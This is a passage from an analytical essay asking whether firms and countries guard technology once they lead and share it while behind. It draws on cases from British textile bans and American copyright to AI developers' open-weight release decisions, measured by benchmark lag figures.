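Amazon responded by developing the last version released under the old licence into OpenSearch. In August 2024, Elastic partly reopened its software by adding an open source licence for the core code. That licence lets other companies host the software if they publish any changes they make. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, explained that Amazon was by then fully committed to its own version, so the new licence exposed Elastic to much less competition from Amazon than the old one had. Elastic's revenue roughly doubled between the financial years 2021 and 2024, to about 1.3 billion dollars. Closing the software evidently didn't ruin the business, though nobody knows how it would have done under the old licence.

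### Tesla's patent pledge

Tesla was the best-known maker of electric cars when its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced on 12 June 2014 that it would not sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". Nissan sold more electric cars, but Tesla's went much further on a charge, so Tesla opened its patents while it had the better technology. Musk argued that Tesla's real competition was the huge number of petrol cars the world's factories made every day, not other electric cars, which the large manufacturers were hardly making.

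Musk's argument is close to Bessen and Nuvolari's. Tesla sold only about 22,000 cars in 2013, and electric cars made up less than 1% of the market. The price of petrol cars largely determined what buyers would pay for an electric one, so another maker of electric cars would take few sales from Tesla and might give people more reason to build charging stations. Tesla was strong among makers of electric cars but tiny and new in the car market as a whole, and Musk chose to treat it as a newcomer.

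The pledge also gave away less than it seemed to. Patent offices had already published the patents, so Tesla gave up a right to sue but revealed no secrets. Tesla's later terms excluded companies that asserted their own patents against it. It kept guarding its unpublished know-how, and in 2020 it sued the electric truck maker Rivian for allegedly obtaining trade secrets through former Tesla employees. There is little sign that any large carmaker used the pledged patents in its cars. Tesla had much clearer success with its charging connector, which it opened to other companies in November 2022. Ford and General Motors adopted the connector the next year, when Tesla was much larger and had become the leading seller of electric cars in the United States.

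### How much weight the cases can bear

The cases support a weaker claim, that a firm tends to guard a technology when it earns its money from selling that technology and its main competitors could use it too. Taking the lead often creates both conditions, as it did for the Wrights. But a leader may never meet them, as with the Cornish mines, and a firm may meet them whatever its rank, as Elastic did once Amazon was hosting its software.

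These are also the cases people remember, because a well-known firm changed course in public. Such lists rarely include firms that stayed closed while they were behind, whether they went bankrupt or eventually took the lead. Less famous examples can contradict the pattern. Apple began licensing its Macintosh operating system to other computer makers in 1995, when it was losing ground to Windows. It ended the arrangement in 1997, when it was even further behind, because the licensed computers were taking its own customers.

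A study of a whole industry avoids some of this bias. Osterloh and Rota cite research on the 115 firms that worked on flat-panel displays between 1969 and 1989, before large-scale production began. At least 80 of them published scientific papers, and the firms that shared relevant knowledge had more valuable patents. That may be because the best firms employed the best scientists, who like to publish. The stronger firms did not become more secretive in those years, probably because they had little to sell yet.

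Nineteenth-century firms also gave away less than an AI developer does when it publishes weights. Gilmour couldn't get his own loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. One historian of the Bessemer process thought only three or four people in America could build and run a plant. A competitor with the drawings still needed someone who knew how to use them, which protected the firms that shared. But anyone with enough computers can run a published model the day it appears. People with the skills to make the next model are still scarce, so the comparison with looms and steel mills fits training methods better than weights.

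Software is a closer comparison to model weights because copies are free and work immediately. But a rival can keep developing the last open version of a program, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch. Personal computer makers did much the same with IBM's old design. Building a successor to a published AI model is harder because the weights alone are not enough. An old model also becomes outdated within months, while IBM's design stayed useful for years. An AI developer that stops publishing may therefore face less competition from products built on its earlier releases than IBM or Elastic did, although its users can still switch to another developer's open model.

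## How did countries behave when they went from borrowing technology to leading in it?

Governments also choose between spreading a technology and guarding it, but they choose for many industries at once, whose interests rarely align. England started as a borrower. In the fourteenth century, Edward III offered foreign artisans protection from competition if they settled in England and taught their trades to English apprentices. Two hundred years later, under Elizabeth I, the crown also gave foreign artisans temporary monopolies on the techniques they brought. *Trade Secrets* (Ben-Atar, 2004) explains that early English patents rewarded people for introducing a technique, whether or not they had invented it, because the English widely believed that continental technology was better than their own.

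### Britain's bans

By the early eighteenth century, other countries wanted British skills. In 1718, when the French were hiring English watchmakers and ironworkers, Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for employers abroad. Workers who ignored an official warning to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. Foreign governments kept recruiting. According to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from the European heritage network ERIH, John Holker, who was born near Manchester and supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French government for several decades. He collected samples of English tools and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France.

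*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws against emigration and machine exports between 1695 and 1799. Parliament banned the export of knitting frames in 1695, tools for wool and silk in 1749, and tools for cotton and linen in 1774. From 1781, the ban also covered plans and models of textile machines. An Irish act of 1785 set the penalty for recruiting a textile worker at £500 and a year in prison, while exporting textile tools carried a lower penalty of £200 and forfeiture of the tools.

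The Board of Trade, a government department, did much to coordinate enforcement of the export ban. Jeremy studied its records and concluded in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. Parliament also made exceptions, such as letting manufacturers export cards, simple hand tools for straightening fibres before spinning, because the ban was putting people out of work.

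Emigrants could also lie about their trade. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got his tools out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a joke from an old poem, that whoever imposes an oath makes it, and the officers laughed. Jeremy found few documented cases like this, though people who had lied to leave had good reason not to record it.

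Samuel Slater, the most famous of the emigrants, had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame. In October 1788, Pennsylvania awarded £100 to a mechanic named John Hague for a carding machine. Jeremy notes that Slater decided to leave after reading in a newspaper about this reward and the state's support for a society that promoted manufacturing. He sailed in 1789 without drawings or models, which officials could have seized. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines that did not work properly. Slater built new ones from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power.

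British firms relied on secrecy as well as the law. Many mill owners turned strangers away, and some mills looked like castles, with high walls and a gatehouse. Workers also had reason to keep secrets, because they knew that teaching foreigners would eventually lower their wages. One Norfolk manufacturer did let foreigners in, reasoning that a complicated machine would look even harder to copy once they had seen it.

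### Why Britain gave up its controls

Britain's Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, after free traders had argued, following Adam Smith, that it violated workers' liberty. Parliament kept controls on machinery exports until 1843, though the Board of Trade licensed some of them. For those nineteen years, mechanics could legally take their knowledge of how to build spinning machines abroad, even though exporting the machines still required permission.

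Manufacturers disagreed about how much the remaining controls achieved. Henry Maudslay, a leading London engineer, told a parliamentary committee in the 1820s that the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Mill owners from Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model was not enough and a foreigner would need a full-size machine. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said the French had obtained English machines but failed to get them working. Jeremy thinks Maudslay overestimated foreign engineers because they did not yet have the precise metal-cutting tools he had developed. The testimony also suited each side's business, since an engineer who wanted to sell abroad gained if the committee thought the ban pointless, and a mill owner with foreign competitors gained if it thought the ban worked.

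Many industrialists opposed Britain's export controls because the controls lost them foreign customers and they expected other countries to work harder on their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, had started building textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's business grew into one of the largest engineering firms in Europe. The ban protected it from British competitors. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce still wanted to keep textile machines in Britain, although its members favoured free trade in most other goods.

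Britain ended its export controls on machinery when it led the world in both cotton goods and machine building, which shows that leaders don't always guard their technology. The controls were widely evaded, and British machine makers could sell more abroad without them. Machine makers gained from these exports, even though mill owners saw them as helping foreign rivals.

### The United States as a borrower

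Americans built much of their early industry on British technology. Ben-Atar writes that the founders supported technology piracy to make the new country economically strong and politically independent. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, called for rewards for people who brought valuable secrets from abroad. State governments paid to import smuggled machines, according to a New Yorker article that draws on Ben-Atar's research.

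Federal patents were supposed to go only to original inventors, but Americans also obtained them for technology they had copied. William Pollard of Philadelphia applied in 1790 to patent a spinning machine openly based on Arkwright's 1769 frame, with two later English improvements. He seems to have used only two pairs of rollers where Arkwright used four, so his machine could not draw out the cotton as far.

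Early US patent law favored American inventors over foreign ones. Congress limited patents to American citizens in 1793. When it opened the system to all foreigners in 1836, it charged Americans $30, most foreigners $300, and subjects of Britain, the country Americans had copied most, $500.

Yet borrowers also guarded what they had acquired. In March 1788 Pennsylvania restricted exports of manufacturing machines for two years, although it exempted textile cards because Philadelphia already made enough of them for the whole continent. French manufacturers who had lured workers from England used contracts and debts to keep them, and employers and police ran a passport system that made it hard for them to leave. Francis Cabot Lowell studied the power loom in British mills in 1810 and 1811 and later founded the Boston Manufacturing Company, which stopped licensing its loom to most competitors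 in 1823. These borrowers were behind Britain but ahead of other Americans or other French firms, and they guarded their technology from those weaker rivals.

### American copyright until 1891

The United States let anyone reprint foreign books without paying long after it had become an industrial power. The Copyright Act of 1790 allowed American authors to stop others from reprinting their work, but gave foreign authors no such right. As a result, British novels were cheap and popular. When Charles Dickens complained about the unpaid reprinting on his American tour in 1842, newspapers that profited from it attacked him.

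American authors also had reason to complain, because publishers had to pay them but could reprint Dickens for free. The publisher Samuel Goodrich estimated that American works made up about 30% of the books published in the country in 1820 and about 70% by 1850. Congress waited another forty years to change the law, which suggests that national self-interest alone didn't decide the matter.

The main American publishers had little reason to want copyright for foreign authors while they informally agreed not to reprint one another's. They often paid a British author for early proofs, and the agreement kept the others from reprinting that author's work. In the 1870s, newcomers ignored the agreement and sold foreign novels for as little as 10 cents. It no longer protected the established publishers' investment, so many of them joined authors in asking for a copyright law. Printers' unions dropped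 their opposition once Congress agreed to protect foreign books only if American workers set the type.

Congress passed the law in March 1891. It protected foreign authors only if their countries gave Americans similar rights, and the typesetting rule still left many of them unprotected. The United States did not join the main international copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, until 1989. It ratified the main international patent agreement much earlier, in 1887, when it was already a major exporter of technology. For several years, the United States asked other countries to respect American inventions while Americans freely reprinted foreign books. Its policy followed each industry's position more closely than the country's overall position.

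### Two countries without patents

The Netherlands and Switzerland went further than the United States and did without patents for decades. The economist Eric Schiff studied both countries in *Industrialization without National Patents* (1971). The Dutch abolished their patent law in 1869 and did not have another in force until 1912. Switzerland had no lasting national patent law until 1888, and that law did not cover chemical processes until 1907.

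The Netherlands and Switzerland both industrialised despite their lack of patents. Philips began making light bulbs in the Netherlands in 1891 without having to pay foreign patent holders. Chemical firms in Basel copied German dyes and became strong enough to worry the Germans. Schiff found no sign that the lack of patents had held back either country's industry overall, though he did not conclude that other countries would do as well without them. Dutch and Swiss inventors could still patent their inventions in larger countries, where protection was worth most.

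Catching up only partly explains why the Netherlands and Switzerland changed their patent policies. The Dutch abolished patents largely because free traders considered them monopolies and the old law worked badly. They restored patents after other governments accused them of taking advantage of foreign inventors. Swiss watchmakers were established leaders who feared losing their position, and they became more interested in patents after the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 showed how far American competitors had come. Swiss chemical firms resisted patents for longer, until Germany threatened to raise duties on Swiss dyes.

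### Do leaders kick away the ladder?

In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang argues that rich countries deny poorer ones the methods they used to get rich. He took the phrase from Friedrich List, a German economist who in 1841 accused Britain of building its industry behind tariffs and then preaching free trade to everyone else. Chang says rich countries also used other policies, including industrial spying, recruiting foreign workers and weak protection for foreign inventions. The United States pirated British machines and later became, in Ben-Atar's account, the world's foremost advocate of international intellectual property law. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Patent Pending*, Ben-Atar said that developing countries respond to Western demands by pointing out that the West once did the same.

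The 1995 TRIPS agreement has made the American path harder to follow by requiring members of the World Trade Organization to protect inventions in nearly every field of technology for at least 20 years. Hall (2020), in *Patents, Innovation, and Development*, observes that many countries can therefore no longer develop by imitation before strengthening their patent laws. She also reports that high-income countries receive essentially all of the world's intellectual property royalties, while the share paid by middle-income countries rose from 9% to 16% after 1991.

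The economic historian Douglas Irwin criticised Chang for studying mainly countries that succeeded. If many countries copied foreign technology and stayed poor, copying may not be what made Britain and the United States rich. Americans also had an accessible patent system for their own inventions from 1790, so US protection was not weak in every sense. Hall cites research on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that is more favourable to Chang, since all three learned a great deal from foreign technology while their protection was weak.

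Chang's argument about motive is harder to establish. A drug company that presses for patents in India wants revenue, whether or not its government wants to keep India poor. Britain also fits the argument badly, because in 1843 it began to let other countries buy the machines that had made it rich. List would have answered that British free trade was a way of staying ahead, because cheap British goods could ruin young industries elsewhere. On that view, opening trade and restricting it both count as kicking away the ladder, so the theory can't predict which a leader will choose.

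### Patent law and income

A country might also tighten its laws to help its own inventors, not to hold others back. Chen and Puttitanun (2005) start from this possibility in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries*. In their model, a government sets one level of protection for two industries. In the first, a domestic firm copies a better foreign product. Weak protection lets it make a closer copy, so the foreign firm has to charge less. In the second, one domestic firm develops a new product and another copies it, so weak protection discourages the developer from investing.

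As a country's technical ability improves, it gets better at both copying and inventing. If copying improves more at first, the government gains by weakening protection, then strengthening it later when inventing becomes more important. In one numerical example, the best level of protection on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.67 for a country with almost no technical ability, falls to 0.63 as ability rises, then climbs to 0.83 at the highest ability. The model doesn't always produce this U-shape, which depends on how quickly the two abilities grow.

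The published article tests the idea on 64 developing countries from 1975 to 2000. A working-paper version, Chen and Puttitanun (2002), covers the same number of countries up to 1995. It finds that patent protection is weakest at an income of about $2,010 per person in 1995 dollars, and stronger in both poorer and richer countries. It measures protection with an index from 0 to 5 that scores each country's patent law every five years on features including how long patents last, what they cover and how owners can enforce them. The regression controls for permanent differences between countries, and for education, economic freedom, trade and WTO membership.

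The curve is shallow. By the paper's estimates, protection would be about 6% lower at $2,010 than at $500, and about 9% higher at $10,000 than at $2,010. For a country with an average score of 2.3, each change is less than a quarter of a point. The regression also does not control for the tightening of patent laws around the world, which could explain part of the rise among countries whose incomes were growing.

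Briggs (2010), in *Intellectual property rights and development*, argues that the U-shape comes from comparing different countries, and that a typical country doesn't follow it as it grows. Governments rarely weaken protection once they have it, unless the political system changes. La Croix and Liu, in *The Effect of GDP Growth on Pharmaceutical Patent Protection, 1945-2005*, looked for the pattern in drug patents in 154 countries. They sometimes found it when they compared countries in a single year, but did not find it in any country over time. It is therefore doubtful that countries weaken protection as they grow, as the falling half of the curve suggests. The rising half has more support. Hall finds that countries tend to strengthen patent protection during or after industrial development, and gives China as an example. China thoroughly revised its patent system in 2008, long before its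 recent controls on AI technology, after it had reached the frontier in some fields and could no longer advance in them by imitation.

Trade pressure may explain some of this better than a country's own inventors do. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Trade* (Auriol, Biancini and Paillacar, 2022) compared protection in 112 countries with the size of each country's home and export markets. Countries with small home markets and those with the largest ones protected intellectual property more than countries in between. Export markets influenced protection only when the trading partners had strong protection themselves. Nicaragua, for example, sends exports worth more than 12% of its national income to the United States, and accepted strong rules in return for better access to the American market. Large emerging economies such as Brazil and India are better able to refuse such terms.

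The two studies also disagree about the effects of stronger patent protection. Chen and Puttitanun find that it leads a developing country's residents to apply for more patents. Auriol and colleagues find that it leads residents to apply for fewer in manufacturing, with some evidence of more patents for foreigners. Hall points out that stronger patent laws reliably increase patenting but have a much less certain effect on innovation, so neither result settles whether residents invent more.

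Patent law is also an imperfect guide to secrecy, because patents disclose inventions, while Britain's bans were meant to stop foreigners from learning about the machines. A country near the frontier can have strong patents, bans, both or neither. In 1843, for example, Britain had patents but was giving up its bans.

### What guarding achieved

A country's technological rank seems to have influenced policy mainly by changing which businesses had something to lose. American publishers asked for foreign copyright when cheap reprints began to hurt them, and Swiss watchmakers wanted patents when they began to fear foreign imitators. In Britain, a growing machine-building industry lobbied strongly to allow the technology to be exported. A government's decision to guard a technology is therefore weak evidence that guarding it benefits the whole country, and even weaker evidence that the attempt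 will work.

Britain's bans may have delayed the rise of foreign competitors, but they did not prevent it. Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, and Slater's copy began work 21 years later. The war of independence and the small American market also contributed to the delay, and Jeremy attributes the timing to market forces and technical obstacles as well as to British policy. Nobody can say how much of the delay the laws caused. Even a five-year delay would have been valuable to British mill owners, who could sell cloth to Americans in the meantime.

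The Irish act rightly punished recruiting workers more severely than exporting tools, and modern governments that restrict AI researchers' travel are acting on the same idea. In 1783, someone shipped a spinning mule, one of the most advanced English machines, to Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known spinning jenny, could not assemble it. Slater arrived six years later without a machine and had a mill running in about a year.

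## What have AI companies done as their position changed?

AI companies offer a closer test of the claim than textile mills or browser makers, because several have changed their release policies within a few years and independent testers measure how far each model is behind the best one. These measurements are rough, so a developer's position on a given date is often uncertain by a few months.

### How far behind are open models?

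Testers usually combine a model's results on many tests into a single score, or index. Artificial Analysis, the firm that ranked Kimi K3 third in July 2026, publishes one, and the research group Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A gap in points is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

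On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points on an Artificial Analysis index for comparing models over long periods. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. The lag on the day of release is therefore a better guide to what a developer knew when it decided to publish. By Raschka's figures, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Ergo in December.

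Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was about three months. Points don't convert to months at a fixed rate, since about 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

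Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different kind of data to estimate that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. It draws on estimates by the testing organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' limit doubles every 5.5 months, so they were at the open models' present level about 4.4 months ago. Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

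Mozilla also finds that the open models' limit doubles faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a similar forecast has already failed. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend line to predict that the gap would close around 3 December, while warning that a single index is incomplete. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for that date.

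Open models do better in user votes. On LMArena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, Kimi K3 immediately took first place for building web pages. But on a test of professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. By the standard formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the same kind of user votes, writes that open models have never taken a clear lead.

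### Why the estimates differ

The gap between open and closed models depends on the skill being tested. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model for computer security, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six or seven months earlier. Open models are also about seven months behind on an Epoch test of whether models can understand photographs of half-built furniture. They are closest in coding, where many Chinese developers have focused.

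The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers train their models on material resembling the public tests. If so, the usual figures of three or four months are too low, because most indexes rely heavily on public tests.

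A small change in score can also make a large difference to the lag. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 146.6 on the ECI when it came out in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, so by Raschka's method GLM-5 was ten months behind. The top score then barely rose until GPT-5 came out in August. If GLM-5 had scored one point more, it would have been six months behind. Epoch's margin of error for GLM-5's score is several points in each direction.

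Even an accurate lag can make an open model look closer to the leader than it is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points on the main Artificial Analysis index, to a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points. The lag measures how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, but not how long its developer, Z.ai, will need to reach 60. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

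Scores don't show whether a model is good enough to sell, either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding that earns Anthropic its money. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if the paper is broadly right, a developer three months behind in 2026 had much more to gain by closing its model than one four months behind in early 2025.

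### OpenAI

OpenAI was among the leaders in text generation when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had published a model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description. OpenAI also had no sales to protect, since it did not start selling access to its models until June 2020.

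OpenAI had a clear lead by March 2023, when it released GPT-4 without publishing its weights. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" also left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI had cited safety before, but now it openly cited competition too. This fits the claim, since OpenAI was a leader with a product to sell and guarded both its weights and its methods.

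DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced the first model of the same type. At the end of January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on Reddit and wrote that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. He also wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, but that not everyone there agreed and changing course was not its top priority.

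On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two gpt-oss models, its first open language models since GPT-2, under a licence that allows almost any use. Altman said he wanted people to be able to build on open AI from the United States. The larger model scored 140.8 on the ECI. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model. It scored 150.0, only 2.6 points more than the latest model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

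With gpt-oss, OpenAI gave away very little that users could not already get. Alibaba had published a model with a score of 145.8 eleven days earlier, so gpt-oss was probably not the best free model, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI seems to have taken the mixed approach open to a leader with a shrinking lead, but the lesser model it published had little to attract users.

### Meta

Meta was behind its competitors when it released the first Llama in February 2023. According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, proposed open release. The company's lawyers warned that this could bring trouble with regulators, but Zuckerberg agreed to LeCun's proposal because Meta urgently needed to attract talent and excitement.

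Meta kept publishing its best model as it caught up. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it, closer than DeepSeek would later be with R1 or Moonshot with Kimi K3. If Meta had been planning to publish only until it had a competitive model, this would have been a natural time to stop.

Users were disappointed with Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025, and the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that this reception led Meta to change its strategy. In July, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about AI that surpasses human abilities. He wrote that such AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a sign that Meta might soon publish less.

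On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model. It planned to give selected partners API access and said it might open later versions, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, compared with 157.7 for the best closed model at the time. By Raschka's method, Meta was 62 days behind. Given Epoch's margin of error, Meta could have been level with the leaders or more than four months behind.

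Muse Spark also beat Kimi K2.6, a leading open model that Moonshot published twelve days later, by 3.5 points. Meta thus had something that users could not download elsewhere, even though it did not have the best model. The threshold model predicts that a follower in this position will close its weights, if the follower's lead is measured against open models. But the threshold model also predicts a high threshold for a company that earns its money from advertising, so Meta's decision is still somewhat surprising.

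Meta partly reversed that decision four months later, on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that it was Meta's first open model in more than a year. Meta had trained it on data from Muse Spark, so users received some of the larger model's abilities without its weights. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes an essay Zuckerberg published the same day, in which he said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

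Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, Meta returned to open weights partly because it was behind, which fits the claim.

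Meta also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark itself within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026). It did so on 15 October, calling the release Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, which was Meta's most advanced model on the market when Zuckerberg made the promise. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the open version extra safety training. The licence lets many developers use it for free but has "limited commercial terms".

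Meta has therefore published the weights of a Muse model, but not of its best one. Three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder. It could still call Muse Spark Open the most capable American open model because it kept Muse Wonder closed. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its main index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though the score does not cover a larger version, Muse Wonder Full. Even so, Meta seems to be guarding its best model while well behind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies that trail publish their weights.

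### Google, Anthropic and Mistral

Google has kept much the same policy whether behind or ahead. It sells its strongest models, the Gemini series, as closed services and publishes smaller ones called Gemma. It released the first Gemma models in February 2024, when it trailed OpenAI. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI by more than 3 points, and in April 2026 Google published Gemma 4, whose largest version has 31 billion weights. A developer that publishes only small models doesn't need to change its policy when it takes the lead, because its strongest models were already closed.

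Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. It says it guards them for safety reasons, including the risk that criminals or hostile governments could steal and misuse them. It was behind OpenAI when it launched Claude in March 2023 and still behind in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4 on the ECI and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3. By December 2026, it had the best model on public sale. Anthropic guarded its weights just as closely when it was behind, but researchers who looked only at December 2026 would count it as evidence that leaders guard their weights.

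xAI publishes its models after it has replaced them, or is about to. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4.

Mistral, the French developer, has changed its policy on releasing weights more than once. Its first models, from September 2023, were fully open. In February 2024, it released Mistral Large as a closed model and described it as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. That July, it published the weights of a successor but required companies to buy a licence for commercial use. In December 2025, when American and Chinese developers were well ahead, it released Mistral Large 3 under a licence that allows almost any use.

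Whether Mistral's history fits the claim depends on how one measures position. By rank, it appears to fit well, since Mistral withheld the weights of its best model when it ranked near the top and published its best weights again after falling back. But Mistral Large, which ranked second by the company's account, was weaker than GPT-4, which was almost a year old. Measured by how many months it trailed the leader, Mistral was already far behind when it withheld the weights.

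### Alibaba

Alibaba has moved back and forth between paid and open models since early 2025. In January 2025, it offered Qwen2.5-Max only as a paid service. That spring, it published the weights of its strongest Qwen3 model, and it released an improved version in July. In September, it introduced the larger Qwen3-Max, which Epoch records as available only through an API. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026), published in a newspaper Alibaba owns, lists Qwen3-Max among the first Chinese models with more than a trillion weights.

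In spring 2026, Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus as a paid service. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes a wider shift in which Alibaba releases models first, and sometimes only, on its own API. Alibaba continued to publish smaller Qwen models but kept the larger ones for paying customers.

Alibaba was probably not near the frontier when it did this. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on the ECI, about 5 points below GPT-5 and slightly below the open Qwen3 model from July. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, nearly 9 points behind the best American model of the time. Its lead in China ended three weeks later, when Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Epoch's margins of error are wide enough to change the order of the Chinese models, and they don't entirely rule out that Alibaba matched or surpassed the American leaders.

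If Epoch's central estimates are about right, Alibaba was behind at the time of these releases and still guarded its best model. It can sell a closed model to its existing cloud customers even when a slightly better one is free elsewhere, an advantage few other Chinese developers have.

Alibaba changed its plans again in July 2026. Within days of Kimi K3's launch, it previewed Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, and announced that it would soon publish them, according to Guangming Online. In August, GDN Online named the model's Max version, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the best American systems. Alibaba had kept the Max version of Qwen3 closed, so promising to open a model of this size was a reversal even before any weights appeared. Exclusivity had become worth less to Alibaba because another Chinese developer had just published a stronger model than any Alibaba was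 selling.

### DeepSeek and Z.ai

DeepSeek's licences have become more permissive. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, forbade certain uses. A month later, the company released R1, which was 130 days behind the frontier, under the MIT licence. It has used the same licence for later models, including the V4-Pro weights of August 2026. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng explained the company's openness as part of its culture and a way to attract staff.

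DeepSeek's distance from the frontier hasn't shrunk steadily. Its V3.2 model of December 2025 was 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. DeepSeek was still well behind in some respects, so the claim that developers guard their weights once they catch up gives no reason to expect it to stop publishing.

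DeepSeek does lead by some measures of use, though. On 3 August 2026, it overtook Google as the developer with the most weekly requests on OpenRouter, a position Google had held for 51 weeks. OpenRouter handles only part of the market's requests, and its figures include requests to DeepSeek's models that run on other companies' servers. DeepSeek still published V4-Pro's new weights ten days later, and raised its own prices rather than guard the weights.

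Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5 in February 2026 on terms that Epoch classes as unrestricted. GLM-5 was about 9 points behind the leader on the ECI. By June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the first model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis index, and in October GLM-5.3 was the best open model for computer security. The company appears to have moved closer to the frontier during the year and has continued to publish its weights. But it was still behind on all of these measures, so it has not yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of a leading model, which is the choice that matters most for the claim.

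### Moonshot and the new American releases

Moonshot has come closer to the frontier with its latest open models than any other developer in Raschka's comparison. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. If developers stopped publishing weights as soon as they got close to the frontier, Moonshot would likely have been one of the first to stop.

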